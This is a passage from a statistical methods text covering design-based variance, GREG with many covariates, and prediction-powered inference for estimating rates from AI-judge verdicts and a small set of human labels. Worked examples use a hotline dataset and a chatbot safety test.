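Survey statisticians usually treat the outcomes as fixed numbers and the lottery as the only source of chance. This is design-based inference, and its target is the average outcome of the units in the population. Superpopulation inference treats those units as random draws from a larger population, and its target is that larger population's mean, E[Y⁰]. The confidence intervals in the earlier sections are for superpopulation inference.

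For the hotline data, both approaches give an estimate of 0.31 but different standard errors. The design-based variance uses the formula above with c = μ₀. Group 1 contributes 400 × 0.09 × 0.25 = 9 to the sum, group 2 contributes 300 × 0.21 × 1 = 63, and group 3 contributes 300 × 0.24 × 4 = 288. The total is 360, so the design-based standard error is √360/1,000 = 0.019.

The standard error for the wider population is 0.024. Observing Y⁰ for all 1,000 calls would not give E[Y⁰] exactly, because another 1,000 calls would have a slightly different average. The variance of an average over 1,000 calls is 0.214/1,000 = 0.00021. Adding it to the design-based variance of 0.00036 gives 0.00057, and its square root is 0.024.

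An agency that wants to know how last year's calls would have turned out can use the smaller figure, if workers' decisions were as good as random within each call type. If it is planning for next year, it needs the larger figure and must also assume that next year's calls will be similar. In AI evaluation, developers often fix the test set in advance. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) consider the design-based target natural there because the test set is the population of interest (*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*). If people labelled every answer in the set, the design-based standard error would be zero.

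### GREG with many covariates

The usual way to estimate GREG's variance is to put the regression's residuals into the design-based formula. Bouhadra and Dagdoug show that the result is too small when the regression has many covariates for the size of the sample. Let κ be the number of covariates divided by the sample size, and f the share of the population in the sample. In large samples, the usual estimate equals the true variance multiplied by

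(1 − κ)(1 − κ(1 − f)) / (1 − fκ)

If the sample is 30% of the population and there are 30 covariates for every 100 sampled units, the usual variance estimate is 61% of the true variance, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 87% of the time. With 80 covariates for every 100 sampled units, the estimate is only 12% of the true variance.

The cause is the same overfitting that made the memorising learner's residuals zero. A regression with as many covariates as sampled units fits every point exactly, even if the covariates are unrelated to the outcome, so the residuals and the estimated variance are all zero.

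The remedy is to replace each unit's residual with the residual it would have if the regression were fitted without that unit. This leave-one-out residual can be computed without refitting, by dividing the ordinary residual by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the unit's outcome influences its own fitted value. Bouhadra and Dagdoug prove that the resulting variance estimate is correct in large samples for any κ below 1. The jackknife, a common alternative, overestimates the variance.

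Their proof assumes independent, normally distributed covariates and the same inclusion probability for every unit. In simulations with 1,000 units, the result also held for uniform covariates and for samples of fixed size. They leave open the case of unequal inclusion probabilities, like those on the hotline.

### An AI judge with a few human labels

Suppose the 1,000 cases are a chatbot's answers to a safety test, and Y = 1 means a human expert would call the answer unsafe. An AI judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, flags the 600 answers in groups 2 and 3. It catches 270 of the 310 unsafe answers but also flags 330 safe ones. Using the judge alone would give an unsafe rate of 0.60, while the true rate is 0.31. The experts have time to label only 100 answers, which are chosen by lottery.

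Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for such data. For an average, prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the mean of the judge's verdicts over all the answers and adds a correction, which they call the rectifier. This is the mean difference between the human label and the judge's verdict among the labelled answers. A later version, PPI++, uses a number λ to control how much the judge counts:

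mean of Y over labelled answers + λ × [mean of Ŷ over all answers − mean of Ŷ over labelled answers]

With λ = 1 this is the original PPI estimator, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge's verdicts. If the labelled sample is drawn from the full set, the variance is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ), the slope from regressing the human labels on the judge's verdicts.

Suppose the judge flagged 66 of the 100 labelled answers and passed the other 34, and that 30 of the flagged answers and 3 of the passed ones are unsafe. The table compares the estimates from this sample. The standard errors are for the average of these 1,000 answers and are calculated from the true rates.

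| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.33 | 0.044 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 0.27 | 0.051 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.37) | 0.308 | 0.041 |

By chance, the sample contains too many flagged answers, 66% instead of 60%. PPI subtracts the full 0.06 from the human average, which is too much, because the probability of being unsafe is only 0.35 higher for a flagged answer than for an unflagged one. PPI is right on average, but with this judge it is less precise than the human labels alone, because Y − Ŷ has a variance of 0.286, compared with 0.214 for Y. PPI++ shrinks the adjustment to 0.022, which has the same effect as reweighting the labelled answers so that flagged ones count for 60%.

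Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, argues that PPI and PPI++ are not new for averages. The PPI estimate is algebraically identical to the difference estimator of 1976, and PPI++ is GREG with λ as the regression coefficient. PPI's main selling point is that it is valid however bad the predictions are, which is the defining property of what survey statisticians call model-assisted estimation. Mozer complains that the machine-learning literature does not fully acknowledge this. That criticism is less fair to the original PPI paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues say that their estimator of a mean is the difference estimator.

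Mozer does credit PPI with several advances. It can estimate any quantity that minimises a convex loss, including quantiles and regression coefficients. PPI++ made the weight on the predictions an explicit choice. A later variant uses sample splitting to handle judges trained on the same human labels, and free software makes the methods easy to apply.

The two traditions also tend to use different variances. The standard PPI formula assumes that the labelled answers are separate from the larger set. If they are a random part of it, the variance for the wider population has the two components from the hotline example:

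(1 − m/n) · Var(Y − Ŷ)/m + Var(Y)/n

where m is the number of labelled answers. Mozer's version of this formula has Var(Ŷ) in place of Var(Y), which is right only if the two are equal. The error is tiny in this example.

Mozer warns that using one correction for every system can bias comparisons between them. Suppose an evaluator tests two chatbots and estimates a single correction from all the human labels together. If the judge overrates one chatbot's answers by 0.10 and the other's by 0.02, the correction cancels out of the comparison, and the first chatbot's estimated advantage is 0.08 too high. More labels don't remove this bias. The evaluator has to estimate a separate correction for each chatbot, as survey statisticians routinely do for subgroups. A similar bias arises if the judge's developer updates it after it has scored the labelled answers but before it scores the rest.

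### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Medical statisticians have a different way to use an imperfect test. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to recover the true rate of a disease from the share of positive tests, p, if the test's sensitivity q₁ (its TPR) and specificity q₀ (1 − FPR) are known:

rate = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the sample above, the judge flagged 30 of the 33 unsafe answers and passed 31 of the 67 safe ones. With p = 0.60, the formula gives 0.17, far below the true rate of 0.31. Its standard error is 0.110, more than twice the standard error from the human labels alone, because the formula's small denominator magnifies errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity.

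In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also show that no standard estimator beats PPI++ with the best λ when both the judge and the humans give yes-or-no answers. In simulations with 2,000 cases and a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

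They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They took between 414 and 494 votes for each of three pairs of models, kept a random 10% as human labels, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. Over 1,000 random splits, these were the results for intervals meant to cover the truth 90% of the time:

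| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ and equivalents | 0.27–0.30 | Close to 90% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval this wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. The PPI++ result is not impressive either. Each split had only 41 to 49 human labels, and the textbook interval from that many labels is about 0.23 to 0.26 wide without any judge, so judges this weak evidently added little or nothing.

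One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it can use sensitivity and specificity from an earlier test with a different share of unsafe answers, provided the judge's error rates have not changed. PPI would be biased if it used the labels from that earlier test, because the average difference between human and judge labels changes with the share of unsafe answers.

When the judge gives a score on a scale, the relationship between that score and the human rating may not be linear. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge whose three grades corresponded to unevenly spaced average ratings. The intervals for all the corrected estimates had about the right coverage, but a flexible regression of the rating on the grade gave the narrowest ones.

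Fitting a flexible regression takes more labels than one test usually has, so Emmenegger and colleagues learn the relationship between the judge's score and the label from related tests, and use a test's own labels for the correction. They prove that this improves on PPI++ in large samples only if the relationship is not a straight line. A yes-or-no judge gives only two possible scores, and two points always lie on a line, so borrowing labels this way can't help.

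### How many labels, and for which answers

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the variance of the doubly robust estimate to plan a study before anyone labels anything. Start with m*, the number of human ratings the study would need if there were no judge. Let R² be the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's scores explain. If the judge scores n answers, Kim's variance equation gives the number of human ratings needed as

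m = n(1 − R²) / (n/m* − R²)

With m* = 200, R² = 0.7 and 2,000 judged answers, m is 65. It can't fall below m*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many answers the judge scores. Once the test set is several times m*, a better judge reduces m more than a larger test set does.

The safety judge in the example has an R² of only 0.14. Combining its 1,000 verdicts with the experts' 100 labels gives an estimate as precise as one from 114 expert labels alone.

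The formula needs a value of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot overstates it, the study will have too few labels, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The calculation also treats human ratings as the truth. If experts disagree because the question is unclear, more labels will only make the estimate of the average opinion more precise.

The labelling rate can vary between groups of cases. In 1934 Neyman showed that the best allocation gives each group a share of the sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. When a judge is used, the relevant standard deviation is that of the differences between the human ratings and the judge-based predictions. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 answers, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match the precision of 200 ratings, the best design needs 33 labels from the first group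 and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Labelling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the reduction is modest. The largest reduction Kim found was 12.9%, when the judge was good for one kind of answer and nearly useless for another.

The best allocation also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. For the unsafe rate in the example, Neyman's rule assigns 71 of the 100 labels to flagged answers and 29 to unflagged ones. This lowers the standard error only from 0.041 to 0.040. For the judge's TPR, the misses matter most, so the same rule assigns 27 labels to flagged answers and 73 to unflagged ones. An evaluator who labels mostly flagged answers will learn little about what the judge misses.

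In the hotline example, the workers' decisions left 320, 150 and 60 recorded outcomes for the three call types, which is far from the best allocation for estimating E[Y⁰]. If a lottery could have chosen the 530 outcomes, the best numbers would have been about 157, 180 and 193, and the design-based standard error would have been 0.012 instead of 0.019. Evaluators can use such a lottery to choose which of a chatbot's answers to label, though no agency could run one on families.

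### When the raters are not a random sample

The guarantee of a known design no longer holds when raters choose which items to rate. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the raters and conversations in a test differ from those in actual use and some raters also skip items or drop out. In the two real data sets they use, 15.4% and 6.9% of the raters gave no usable ratings. PPI and PPI++ assume that the labelled items are a random sample, so they don't correct for either problem.

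Their estimate has the same form as the one Ulichney and Coston use for a new hospital, with a model of human ratings in place of the loss model. The model's inputs include "persona" ratings, which an AI judge gives when told to answer like a person with a given age, race or other background. These ratings need not be accurate, since they are only an extra covariate.

The weight again has one part for the different population and one for the missing ratings. Fitting a separate model for each part and dividing one by the other gives unstable weights when the covariates describe text. Guerdan and colleagues instead learn the weight β directly, by minimising

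E[C·β(W)²] over the test population − 2·E[β(W)] over the target population

where W describes the rater and the text, and C = 1 if the rating exists. The second-county example shows why this works. Labelled type 3 calls make up 0.06 of the first county's calls, and type 3 makes up 0.5 of the second county's. For that type the loss is 0.06β² − 2 × 0.5β, which is smallest at β = 0.5/0.06 = 8.33, the combined weight found earlier.

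They tested the method on three data sets, varying how far the populations differed, how many raters dropped out and how good the persona ratings were. One data set is fully synthetic. PRISM has 1,000 conversations rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100, and DICES has 300 conversations that 25 people each rated for harm from 1 to 4. This is how often nominal 95% intervals covered the true average, over all the conditions:

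| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| PPI with a flexible regression | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, two separate models for the weight | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Some of the improvement on DICES comes from wider intervals, 0.09 compared with 0.05 for PPI with a flexible regression. The estimates were also closer to the truth, with an average error of 0.02 compared with 0.04. The third row shows a risk for evaluators who work with text. The estimator was doubly robust in theory, but poor weights gave it worse coverage on DICES than a method that does not correct for the sampling problem.

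The DICES result is the most informative because its human ratings came from people, whereas GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings in PRISM. Most of the persona ratings in both data sets were copies of these original ratings with controlled errors added. When Guerdan and colleagues used real AI personas on DICES, the personas' ratings had a correlation with the human ratings of only 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, but the doubly robust intervals still had much better coverage than those from the flexible version of PPI.

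All these results assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text the same way in both populations, and that raters who drop out would have rated it like those who stay. If the raters who quit are those who found a conversation most disturbing, they would have rated it more harshly than the remaining raters of the same age and background. The weights would then correct the mix of raters but leave the estimate of harm too low.
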